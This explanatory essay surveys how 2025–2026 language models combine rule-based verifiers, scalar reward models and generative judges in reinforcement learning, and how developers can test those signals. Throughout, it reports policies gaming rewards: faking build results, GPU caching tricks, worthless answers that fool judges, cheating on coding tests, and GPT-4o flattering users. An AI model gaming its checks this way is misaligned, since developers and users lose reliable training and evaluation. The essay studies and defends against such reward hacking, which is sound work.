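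Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (May 2025) lost some accuracy on math and coding benchmarks when its training expanded beyond problems with checkable answers. After a first reinforcement learning stage on such problems, it scored 83.8% on AIME 2024. In two further stages, Alibaba trained it to answer with or without long reasoning, then trained it on more than 20 kinds of general task. Its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 86.8 to 93.8, but its AIME score fell to 81.4% and its score on a coding benchmark fell from 68.4% to 65.7%. Alibaba accepted these losses to make the model more versatile.

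Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) first on human preferences and then on one domain after another, and found that later stages rarely harmed earlier gains. The Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5 (February 2026) on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general requests. It then used models saved from earlier stages as teachers to restore abilities that later stages had weakened.

The order of mathematics and coding training can matter even when programs score both. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that in the smaller models, coding training worked better when it started from a model already trained on mathematics. In the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, mathematics training caused the policy's outputs to lose variety and its performance to decline. The team then alternated mathematics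 and coding, and mathematics performance improved again after the coding stage.

### Separate specialists, merged by distillation

The third arrangement gives each domain its own copy of the model, so a mathematics verifier and a judge of prose never train the same weights. Several developers adopted it in 2026. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes five specialist models for a coding agent, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, for work such as coding and office tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one trained on reasoning and agent tasks and the other on helpfulness, safety and conversation.

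These developers merge their specialists by on-policy distillation, which works as follows:

1. A single model, the student, writes a response to a prompt.
2. A program selects the specialist for that kind of prompt as the teacher.
3. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), which merges four specialists, turns the comparison into an advantage for each token:

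advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. The method limits extreme values so that no single token dominates the update. Unlike a reward for the whole response, this signal identifies which tokens to change.

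However, a single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of how far apart the student and teacher are. Suppose the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.37, but the estimate from one token is −1.10, 0.51 or 1.10, depending on which token the student samples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that such estimates often make training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Saving all those probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last hidden state and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses the whole vocabulary.

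Distillation removes the problem of mismatched reward scales, because every teacher provides token probabilities, whatever reward it was trained on. Some conflict can remain, because the student still has to fit every specialist's behaviour into one set of weights. The student will presumably also copy any behaviour a teacher learned by exploiting its reward, and no verifier or judge checks the response at this stage.

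Specialists can also use settings that would be awkward to combine in one run. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an agent specialist and a reasoning specialist that start from step 120 of a broad RLVR run. The agent specialist trains on 64 prompts at a time, and a single rollout may take two hours. The reasoning specialist trains on 256 prompts at a time, 90% of them in science. In a joint run, the science problems might have to wait for the slowest agent rollout.

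The student can instead imitate recorded responses from the specialists. According to *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), the student then doesn't need to generate its own rollouts, which for agents requires live environments, but the recordings contain only situations that the specialists encountered. If the student makes a mistake that the specialists never made, it has no recorded example of how to recover.

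In Alibaba's tests on Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation from a larger model raised the AIME 2024 score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% in 17,920. These results show that a student can learn efficiently from one strong teacher, but not that it can learn from ten specialists without losing some of their ability.

### DeepSeek: from rules to a policy that judges itself

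DeepSeek has used all three arrangements in turn. It trained the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) with rules that checked answers and format. It said it avoided learned rewards in that part of training because a policy is likely to exploit them during a long training run, and because retraining the reward model takes extra compute and complicates the process.

The final stage added general requests. Rules continued to score reasoning, while scalar models scored helpfulness and safety only for the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the model gained about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard, and its performance in mathematics did not decline. New training prompts also contributed to those gains.

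For DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, coding and search, and then trained a single model to imitate their responses. It next trained that model with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together. Rules scored reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative judge scored general requests against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek reported that the single model performed slightly worse than the specialists after imitation and that the joint reinforcement learning closed the gap.

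*DeepSeek-V4* keeps most of this process but replaces the joint run with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. Each specialist first imitates examples from its domain and then trains with GRPO. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties. It uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check.

For other tasks, DeepSeek prepares training data guided by rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy's judging, so the same network learns to write and assess responses. The report says that V4 does without conventional scalar reward models, and it associates those models with extensive human annotation. In 2025, DeepSeek's main objection was instead reward hacking. V3.2 already used a generative judge for general requests, but V4 makes the policy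 its own judge.

DeepSeek says that this arrangement scores responses very robustly and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It gives no ablation (a comparison in which only that part changes) for either claim. A useful test would train the same specialist with a scalar model, with a separate judge and with itself as the judge, then compare the results on a held-out evaluator. V4's strong benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of this arrangement, because the model also had a new architecture and more training data. DeepSeek also gives no such comparison for its claim that distillation avoids the losses common in joint training and weight merging.

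### Moonshot: from a joint run to nine specialists

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (July 2025) in a joint run with two main kinds of reward. Programs checked mathematics, logic puzzles and code. For instruction-following tasks, programs checked requirements such as length, and a language model judged the rest. A further check targeted responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the policy compared pairs of its own responses using several rubrics. One set described general values, another aimed to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot acknowledged that the rubrics could favour confident answers even when doubt was appropriate.

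Moonshot also kept training the judge on the policy's responses to problems with checkable answers, hoping that learning to recognise correct work there would improve its judgments of essays and advice. Moonshot didn't isolate the effect, and accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to judging prose, though the method is an appealing way to keep a self-judging policy accurate. To limit conflict between tasks, Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task and added a second loss on hand-picked examples so that the policy would not forget them.

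For Kimi K2.5 (February 2026), Kimi Team added generative judges to the verified rewards for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artefacts. The team used several rubrics so that the policy could not adapt to just one. It also organised training by ability, such as coding or reasoning, and combined text and image tasks within each.

Kimi Team tested whether training a model on images made it worse at text. After reinforcement learning on image tasks, the model's scores on two text-only tests rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Training with one set of rewards can therefore improve performance on tasks those rewards don't cover. The comparison is only between the model before and after this training, so the same amount of extra text training might have raised the scores as much.

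K2.5 also has an example of signals that apply for only part of a run. Kimi Team wanted the model to learn to divide large jobs among copies of itself, called subagents. The reward was

reward = task result + λ₁ × subagents started + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished

The second term discourages the model from doing all the work without subagents, which it can easily learn to do early in training. If this were the only extra term, the model could earn reward by starting many pointless subagents, so the third term rewards finishing the subtasks. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the task result. This gives the model less time to exploit the extra terms, although behaviors learned earlier may persist.

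With *Kimi K3* (July 2026), Moonshot moved to separate specialists. The newsletter writer codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot trained nine models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agent and coding tasks) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then merged them through on-policy distillation, using each prompt's domain and effort level to choose the teacher.

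Several of K3's rewards are designed to guard against cheating by the policy. The policy receives −1 if it exceeds the token budget for a problem. On web development tasks, it receives nothing if the project fails to build or if it fakes the result. For GPU programs, it is rewarded for correctness and speed but loses some reward for tricks such as storing earlier inputs or lowering the numerical precision. As codepointer explains, the judge works on a copy of the finished sandbox, so scoring can't change the original. An independent reimplementation of *Kimi K3* also lists a generative reward model for agent tasks, so Moonshot seems to have kept its judges.

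### K2-Horizon: five rewards and a test of merging

*K2-Horizon* gives an unusually full account of its rewards. Its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, began as five specialists:

- **Search.** A language model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.
- **Tool use.** Programs check the final state of a database, and a language model grades other requirements.
- **Office work.** A language model inspects the files that the agent submits and scores them against the task's criteria.
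- **Reasoning.** Rules score code, logic and multiple-choice questions. In mathematics and science, GPT-OSS-120B acts as a judge where the rules fall short.
- **Instructions and abstention.** Programs check constraints such as length and format, and a language model scores rubrics and factual answers.

Judges therefore have a role in all five domains, including several with a correct answer or final state. The report's reward chapter does not describe a scalar reward model.

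Rewards can conflict even within one domain, as in the factual part of the last specialist's training, where half of the questions have an answer and half do not. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.25 and a wrong answer earns 0. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" earns 1 and any attempt earns 0. A policy that couldn't distinguish the two kinds should always abstain, because abstaining would earn 0.625 on average and answering at most 0.5. If only 10% of the questions were unanswerable, such a policy would score higher on average by answering whenever it had more than about a 36% chance of being right on an answerable question. The policy's behaviour therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the reward values.

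The team merged the five specialists by combining their weights directly, which took a few minutes. For most weights, the method averages only over the specialists that changed that weight. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.010 and the other four left it alone, the merged model keeps the full 0.010, whereas a simple average over all five would keep only 0.002. All five specialists had changed the weights that process every token, and merging those weights needed a more elaborate method. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement remained after the merge.

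| Benchmark | Before training | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (reasoning) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (no specialist) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

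The merged model kept about two-thirds of the specialists' gain in banking and nearly all of it in reasoning, and it beat the specialists on the other four targeted benchmarks. Weight merging can therefore work much better than DeepSeek's remarks suggest. But the team didn't distill the same specialists into one model or train one model on all five domains together, so the results don't show which approach is best. On Omniscience, the share of correct answers rose only from 23.5% to 24.5%. The model had mostly learned when to abstain, which fits Yue and Vance's finding that little of a grader's knowledge passes to the policy.

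Training rewards measured improvement less reliably than these benchmarks. The office-work specialist's reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of that increase came from avoiding penalties, such as those for malformed tool calls. Excluding rollouts that ran too long, the search specialist's average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. With those rollouts counted as failures, it rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

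After merging, the team trained the model further on examples generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Some of the released model's behaviour therefore comes from rewards that DeepSeek and Moonshot chose.

### Recent models that kept scalar rewards

Qwen3 used three kinds of reward in its general stage. Rules scored responses where possible, a language model compared responses with reference answers, and a scalar model trained on human preferences scored responses to requests without a reference answer. Alibaba used the scalar model because it can handle a wide range of requests without anyone writing a reference answer for each.

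GLM-5 combined rules, generative judges and outcome reward models (scalar models that score a finished response). Z.ai included scalar models because it considered them efficient for training a policy and steadier in their scores than judges, though easier to exploit. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas a judge that writes a new critique each time may give it a 6 and then an 8, a difference that GRPO can turn into a large advantage.

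But a consistent score can still be wrong. Egashira and colleagues showed in arithmetic experiments that a policy can tolerate many random errors but learns to exploit consistent ones. Using both a scalar model and a judge, as Z.ai did, is a reasonable compromise if their errors differ. Neither Alibaba nor Z.ai established whether its scalar model improved on a good judge alone.

### The reward stacks side by side

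The table gives each model's main signals.

| Model | Date | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Rules and tests | Scalar models, last 400 steps | Successive stages |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Rules; judge with reference | Scalar model | Successive stages |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Rules and tests | Policy as judge, with rubrics | Joint run |
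| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Rules and tests | Generative judge | Joint run |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Rules | Generative judge, with rubrics | Imitation of specialists, then joint run |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Rules and tests | Generative judge | Joint run, then chat stage |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Rules, with judges added | Generative judges, several rubrics | Joint text and image training |
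| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Rules and tests | Rules, scalar models and judges | Successive stages, then distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Rules and tests | Policy as judge, with rubrics | Specialists, then distillation |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Tests with penalties for cheating | Generative judge | Nine specialists, then distillation |
| K2-Horizon, 375B | November 2026 | Rules; judge with reference | Generative judge, with criteria | Five specialists, then weight merging |

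All eleven models use rules or tests where answers are checkable, which supports the first part of the rule of thumb. For open-ended tasks, most of the later models use generative judges, but GLM-5 shows that the change is not universal. The table covers a selection of well-documented models whose developers read and copy one another's reports, so it is better evidence of what developers chose than of what works best.

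### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

In July 2024, OpenAI described a safety reward it had used since GPT-4. A language model answered narrow questions about a response, such as whether a refusal was judgemental, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of the answers to the score from a scalar helpfulness model. In December 2024, it described training its o-series reasoning models with a judge that had access to the company's written safety rules.

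In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update it had withdrawn had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals or what form the main one took.

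In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a language model chose the better of two responses according to written principles. Anthropic then trained a scalar preference model on those choices. The company's documentation for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, still listed Constitutional AI and human feedback among its training methods. Anthropic's 2025 study of cheating on coding tests confirmed that the company also trains on coding tasks with automatic checks.

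Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says the company increased the compute for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards. It also mentions reward modelling as a separate part of training but doesn't say whether any of the reward models were scalar.

These documents show that all three companies have combined checkable rewards with learned ones. They describe models the companies have since replaced, so they don't show whether the leading closed models still use scalar rewards. They also don't report how much each signal contributed or whether the companies trained specialists separately.

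## Testing a reward signal and choosing one for a task

A reward signal that worked for DeepSeek or Moonshot may fail for another developer, because its mistakes matter only on responses that the policy writes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified kind of policy that, over a run of limited length, wrong rewards barely change the outcome if they fall on responses that the starting policy is very unlikely to write. The most useful tests therefore use the policy's own rollouts.

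### Error rates on the policy's own rollouts

The simplest test is to have people label a few hundred rollouts before training and compare their labels with the signal's output. Suppose they label 120 of 400 rollouts right and 280 wrong. If a verifier rejects 18 of the right ones, its false-negative rate is 15%. If it accepts 7 of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 2.5%, and 7 of the 109 rollouts it rewards, or 6%, are wrong. For a signal that gives scores, people can choose the better of two rollouts for the same prompt, and the developer counts how often the signal scores that rollout higher.

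The sample size limits which error rates the test can rule out. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 1% has about a one in seventeen chance of accepting none of 280 wrong answers. Calculating the rates separately for hard prompts also helps, because undeserved rewards do the most harm there.

As with the judges that accepted empty responses, a low error rate on ordinary rollouts is not enough to show that a policy won't learn to exploit a judge. Lyu and colleagues found that six judges were 93% to 99% accurate on the policy's own answers, averaged over right and wrong ones, yet policies learned to exploit several of them. The responses that fooled the judges were almost absent from the policy's output before training, so a developer has to write such responses to test a judge against them.

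### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing is a standard way of testing software, in which a developer feeds a program many altered inputs to find those it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code:

1. Take tasks with known answers and write altered responses of several kinds, such as one that mentions the right value but ends with a different answer. Record whether each response is really correct.
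2. Run the verifier and a stricter version of it on every response.
3. Read the responses that the verifier accepts and the stricter version rejects, and add a check for each kind of mistake.
4. Repeat with new alterations, so that the checks don't fit only the first set.

Ray built verifiers with deliberate bugs and then added the missing checks one at a time. The mathematics verifier, which took the first number it found, accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. The tool-call verifier checked only that the required fields were present and accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Because Ray planted the bugs, these figures can help in deciding which checks to add first, but they don't measure how common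 the bugs are in practice.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but never stated a final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and, like Math-Verify, accepted all 40 right responses, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. A developer should therefore count parsing failures separately from rejections of responses that the program could parse.

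The study used simple simulated learners and trained no language model, so it doesn't show how much damage these flaws would do in a real training run. But the tests need no GPU, so there is little reason to skip them.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Screening a judge in the same way may turn up a dozen flaws, and a developer needs to know which to fix first. Lyu and colleagues' measure, exposure, estimates how many undeserved rewards a flaw produces at each training step:

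exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, which is the expected number of times it fools the judge per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 95% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the first pattern is more urgent.

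Lyu and colleagues tested the measure by trying 14 known patterns of worthless answer on seven judges, using 471 mathematics problems. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included a controlled amount of each. They then sampled it to measure how often each pattern appeared, recorded their predictions, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. Its last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges and gives the probability that a predictor ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

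| Predictor | First exploited pattern identified | Ranking of exploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The value in the last row is below 0.5 because the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more often. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

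Fixing only the top flaw delays exploitation briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken hold first in two of the runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Some patterns with low exposure before training took over late in a run, after the first exploit had spread. A developer should therefore repeat the measurement on saved versions of the policy during training.

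The method covers only flaws that somebody has thought to test, and the evidence comes from one small policy that the researchers had primed to misbehave. *SimHack* (2026) adds that you can't predict when hacking will begin from the starting policy alone, because the timing depends on the whole training recipe, and a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. Still, an incomplete ranked list of flaws is useful, and the screening took Lyu and colleagues about 12 GPU-hours, compared with about 175 for the main training experiment.

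### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Reward-model benchmarks are a good guide when the developer only wants to pick the best of several finished responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

The correlation largely disappears in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. They advise applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading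 the finished model.

Shang and colleagues trained each of four small policies against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. One reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. If the policy's average reward on a prompt is 0.5 and the reward model gives a good response 0.3 and a bad one 0.4, the order is wrong, but training discourages both. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.8, training would reinforce the bad response more than the good one. An adjusted accuracy that ignores the first kind of error usually predicted the results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. The study used another reward model in place of human judgement, so the exact figures may differ with human judges.

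Generative judges have the same problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. Reward rose steadily during training with both judges, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The judge used to train the policy that collapsed had given a bad reason for 59% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, compared with 40% for the other judge. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound raised the correlation between judges' benchmark scores and policy quality from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. The increase is impressive, but it rests on a handful of judges, mostly built from two base models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them.

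Accuracy still matters. When Raychev and colleagues trained a judge that answers immediately, the peak rating of the policy trained with it rose from 476 to 961 Elo points. A developer can sensibly use a benchmark to eliminate weak candidates, then train a small policy briefly with each remaining signal and compare the resulting policies using a held-out evaluator.

### Warning signs during training

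The held-out evaluator needs enough questions to detect a decline. Verma ranked several models on 36 questions and found that the ranking changed with 500 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500, so the smaller test could easily miss a five-point drop in accuracy.

Trusted evaluations are often slow, so it helps to track signs that are quicker to check between them. One is a sudden change in response length, in either direction. Padding makes responses longer, but the worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments were so short that runs dominated by them finished in 2.7 hours instead of at least 5.5. Verma also recommends looking for words that suddenly become common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI, where a reward model meant to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality favoured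 responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The habit spread to later models because OpenAI fine-tuned them on the resulting text.

To investigate such signs, a developer needs the rollouts. Verma logs each one with every component of its reward and the version of the reward code. With this log, a developer can see whether the total is rising only because of a format bonus, and can rescore old rollouts after fixing a bug.

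Detecting an exploit before it appears in the rollouts is harder. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in its project *Leading Indicators of Reward Hacking*. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to cheating on coding problems, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

estimated cheating rate = average of (1 if it cheats, otherwise 0) × p / q

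Here p is the probability that the model would write the opening words, and q is the probability that the method for generating openings produces them. If p is one in a million, q is one in a hundred and the model cheats in half of the attempts, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0001, or 1 in 20,000.

Early in training, the estimates were far too low, by a factor of about 100,000 at the first checkpoint, because most early cheating came from innocent-looking reasoning. In 62.5% of the 56 cheating attempts at one early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", so a keyword search would miss them too. However, the trend in the estimates over the first checkpoints perfectly separated the six kinds of cheating that later became common from ten cases that did not. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, because it mostly distinguished a model fine-tuned on examples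 of cheating from models trained on other data. The test also involved no reinforcement learning.

### Gains that depend on the scorer

The scorer used for evaluation can also give misleading results. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and evaluated the same saved answers with different scorers. Each problem had 32 answers and counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one.

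In mathematics, the choice of scorer hardly mattered. Three rule-based checkers and two language-model judges all found gains of 28 to 33 percentage points, and they never differed by more than 1.1 points about the same model. In code, the two judges gave these results:

| Reward used in training | Solved, according to 72B judge | Solved, according to 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 96.0% | 95.5% |
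| 72B judge, first run | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| 72B judge, second run | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| 7B judge | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The larger judge rates the first two trained models equally and the third lower, while the smaller judge rates the third between the other two. Both judges score the untrained model above 95%, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and Fetanat concludes that the data can't show whether training helped.

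Allowing 32 attempts per problem makes this worse. A judge that independently accepts each wrong program 5% of the time has an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of accepting at least one of 32. The judges scored the untrained model at 84% and 81% with one attempt per problem. A developer should therefore run every evaluator on the untrained model first and choose a measure on which that model scores well below the maximum.

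Fetanat's test program was faulty. For one set of problems it defined the checking function without calling it, and for another it never ran the tests. Fetanat had to discard three models trained on its rewards. The same program scored both training and evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't expose the fault. Submitting a few programs known to be wrong would have exposed it.

On one benchmark, the prompts also left out the name of the function that the tests would call, so correct programs failed. Adding the name raised the share of problems that the untrained Qwen model solved in 128 attempts from 12.5% to 79.4%. When two scorers disagree this much, the problem may be in the prompt rather than in either scorer.

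### Questions that narrow the choice

A developer can choose a signal by working through five questions in order.

1. Can a program decide the whole task, or part of it? If it can decide the whole task, the developer should use a rule-based verifier and spend the effort on testing it. If it can decide a part, the program should score that part, and the remaining questions apply to the rest.
2. Is there a reference answer? If so, a judge can compare the response with it, once the developer has screened the judge for worthless answers that it accepts.
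3. Can experts list what a good response needs? If they can, a judge can score against their rubric. If they recognise quality but can't describe it, their choices between pairs of responses can train a scalar model or a judge.
4. How many scores does training need, and how quickly? A judge may be affordable for 10,000 rollouts but not for ten million. Scalar models return scores soonest, though a small judge can use less compute.
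5. How hard will training optimise the policy? For choosing the best of a few responses, a scalar model with a good benchmark score is usually enough. A run of thousands of steps with little limit on drift will find flaws that a short run would miss, so it calls for the signal that is hardest to exploit.

Judging responses to a single prompt often takes several resources. *Skill-RM* keeps rubrics, reference answers, checklists, programs and rules for resolving conflicts in a library, and its judge loads only those the prompt requires.

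### A numerical physics problem

The policy must calculate the landing speed of a stone that falls 20 metres from rest, ignoring air resistance. The answer is √(2 × 9.81 × 20), or 19.8 metres per second. A program can check the policy's response if it converts units, since 71.3 kilometres per hour is also correct.

The tolerance is difficult to choose. A student who uses 10 for gravity instead of 9.81 gets 20.0, which is 1% too high. A 10% tolerance would accept that answer, but in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a policy trained with such a margin learned to approximate. It is better to state the value of gravity in the prompt and accept only answers within 0.5%.

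Before training, the developer can test the verifier on correct answers in other units and in scientific notation, and on wrong ones such as "19.8 km/h", a list of several speeds, and 392, which omits the square root. If labelled rollouts show that the verifier still rejects many right answers, a language model can recheck the rejected ones, but that model needs screening too. A scalar model has no role in this task, but if the explanation also matters, the developer needs a judge for it.

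### A code change that must pass tests and be readable

Suppose a program mishandles 29 February, and the policy must repair it in a way that colleagues can maintain. Tests can show whether the repair works, but not whether the code is readable. The tests should include dates that the policy hasn't seen and should run on a copy that it can't edit. The tests can be checked by running them on changes they should reject: an empty change, one that handles only the visible dates, and one that prints the expected result without computing it.

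Giving credit for each test passed risks teaching the policy only the easy tests. Shang and colleagues trained a policy on prompts with two formatting requirements. When each requirement earned half the reward and one was much easier, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. In those cases, it could learn both if only responses that met both were rewarded. In other cases with unequal difficulty, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A reasonable rule is to require every test once the policy sometimes passes them all, and to give partial credit only if it never does.

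For readability, the maintainers can list what they look for in a review, such as clear names and no unrelated edits. A program can measure the size of the change, and a judge can assess the rest. Readability should earn a bonus only when the tests pass. This also saves compute, because if 30% of changes pass, the judge only has to run on those. Maintainers can serve as the held-out evaluator by comparing changes from different stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. They should watch for more comments and larger edits, which may raise the judge's score without making the code easier to maintain.

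### A reply to a distressed user

Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply sympathises and gives a list of ways to recover. The other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly prefers the first reply, but only because a list is easier to read. A policy trained with this judge could learn to respond to distressed users with lists.

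No program can check replies for this task, and comparing them with a single reference reply would penalise other good ones. Experienced counsellors can write a rubric with criteria such as acknowledging what happened, not lecturing, and offering help that fits the problem. If the message suggests that the user is in danger, a reply that doesn't direct them to urgent help should get no reward. One overall score for the whole rubric is safer than a weighted sum, as in the medical experiments.

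To test the judge, counsellors can write pairs in which the kinder reply is plain and the colder one is neatly formatted, and read the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. On a benchmark with human explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning gave a bad reason for 12.5% of its correct verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B for 37.9%, although their accuracy differed by only 3.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B's rate would be worrying here, even if its accuracy seemed acceptable.

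Training should be short, and counsellors should rate new replies at intervals. They should read many replies side by side to catch stock phrases like those in Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs. If the rubric misses something the counsellors value, a scalar model trained on their choices could supplement it.

### Should developers make every task checkable?

Verma advises making a task verifiable whenever possible, because a program takes little compute, is consistent and is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. Verma acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and that a checkable reward can still differ from the goal. Verma rates this difference as small for mathematics answers and large for web forms, where a policy can earn points for filling in fields without submitting the form.

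The main objection to this advice is that it changes what the model learns. If a developer replaced "explain why this bridge failed" with a question that has four possible answers, a program could score it perfectly, but the policy would practise picking a cause instead of explaining one. Making the same choice across a whole training set would favour subjects with short, definite answers. Verma chose most of the book's tasks partly because programs could check them, so the book's results are weak evidence about the tasks left out.

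How much this matters depends on how far training on one kind of task carries over to others. Kimi Team found that rewards for image tasks also improved scores on text, but Nvidia found that training on a single kind of task often damaged other abilities. Lai and colleagues used a judge to train a policy on chat prompts, and its score rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on a chat benchmark but fell from 67.6% to 58.3% on a mathematics competition.

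Verma's advice is therefore sound when the check covers everything the developer wants, as in the physics problem. When it covers only part of that, as in the code change, the developer should automate that part and keep a judge for the rest. In the distressed-user example, rewriting the task so that a program could check it would remove the reason for training on it.
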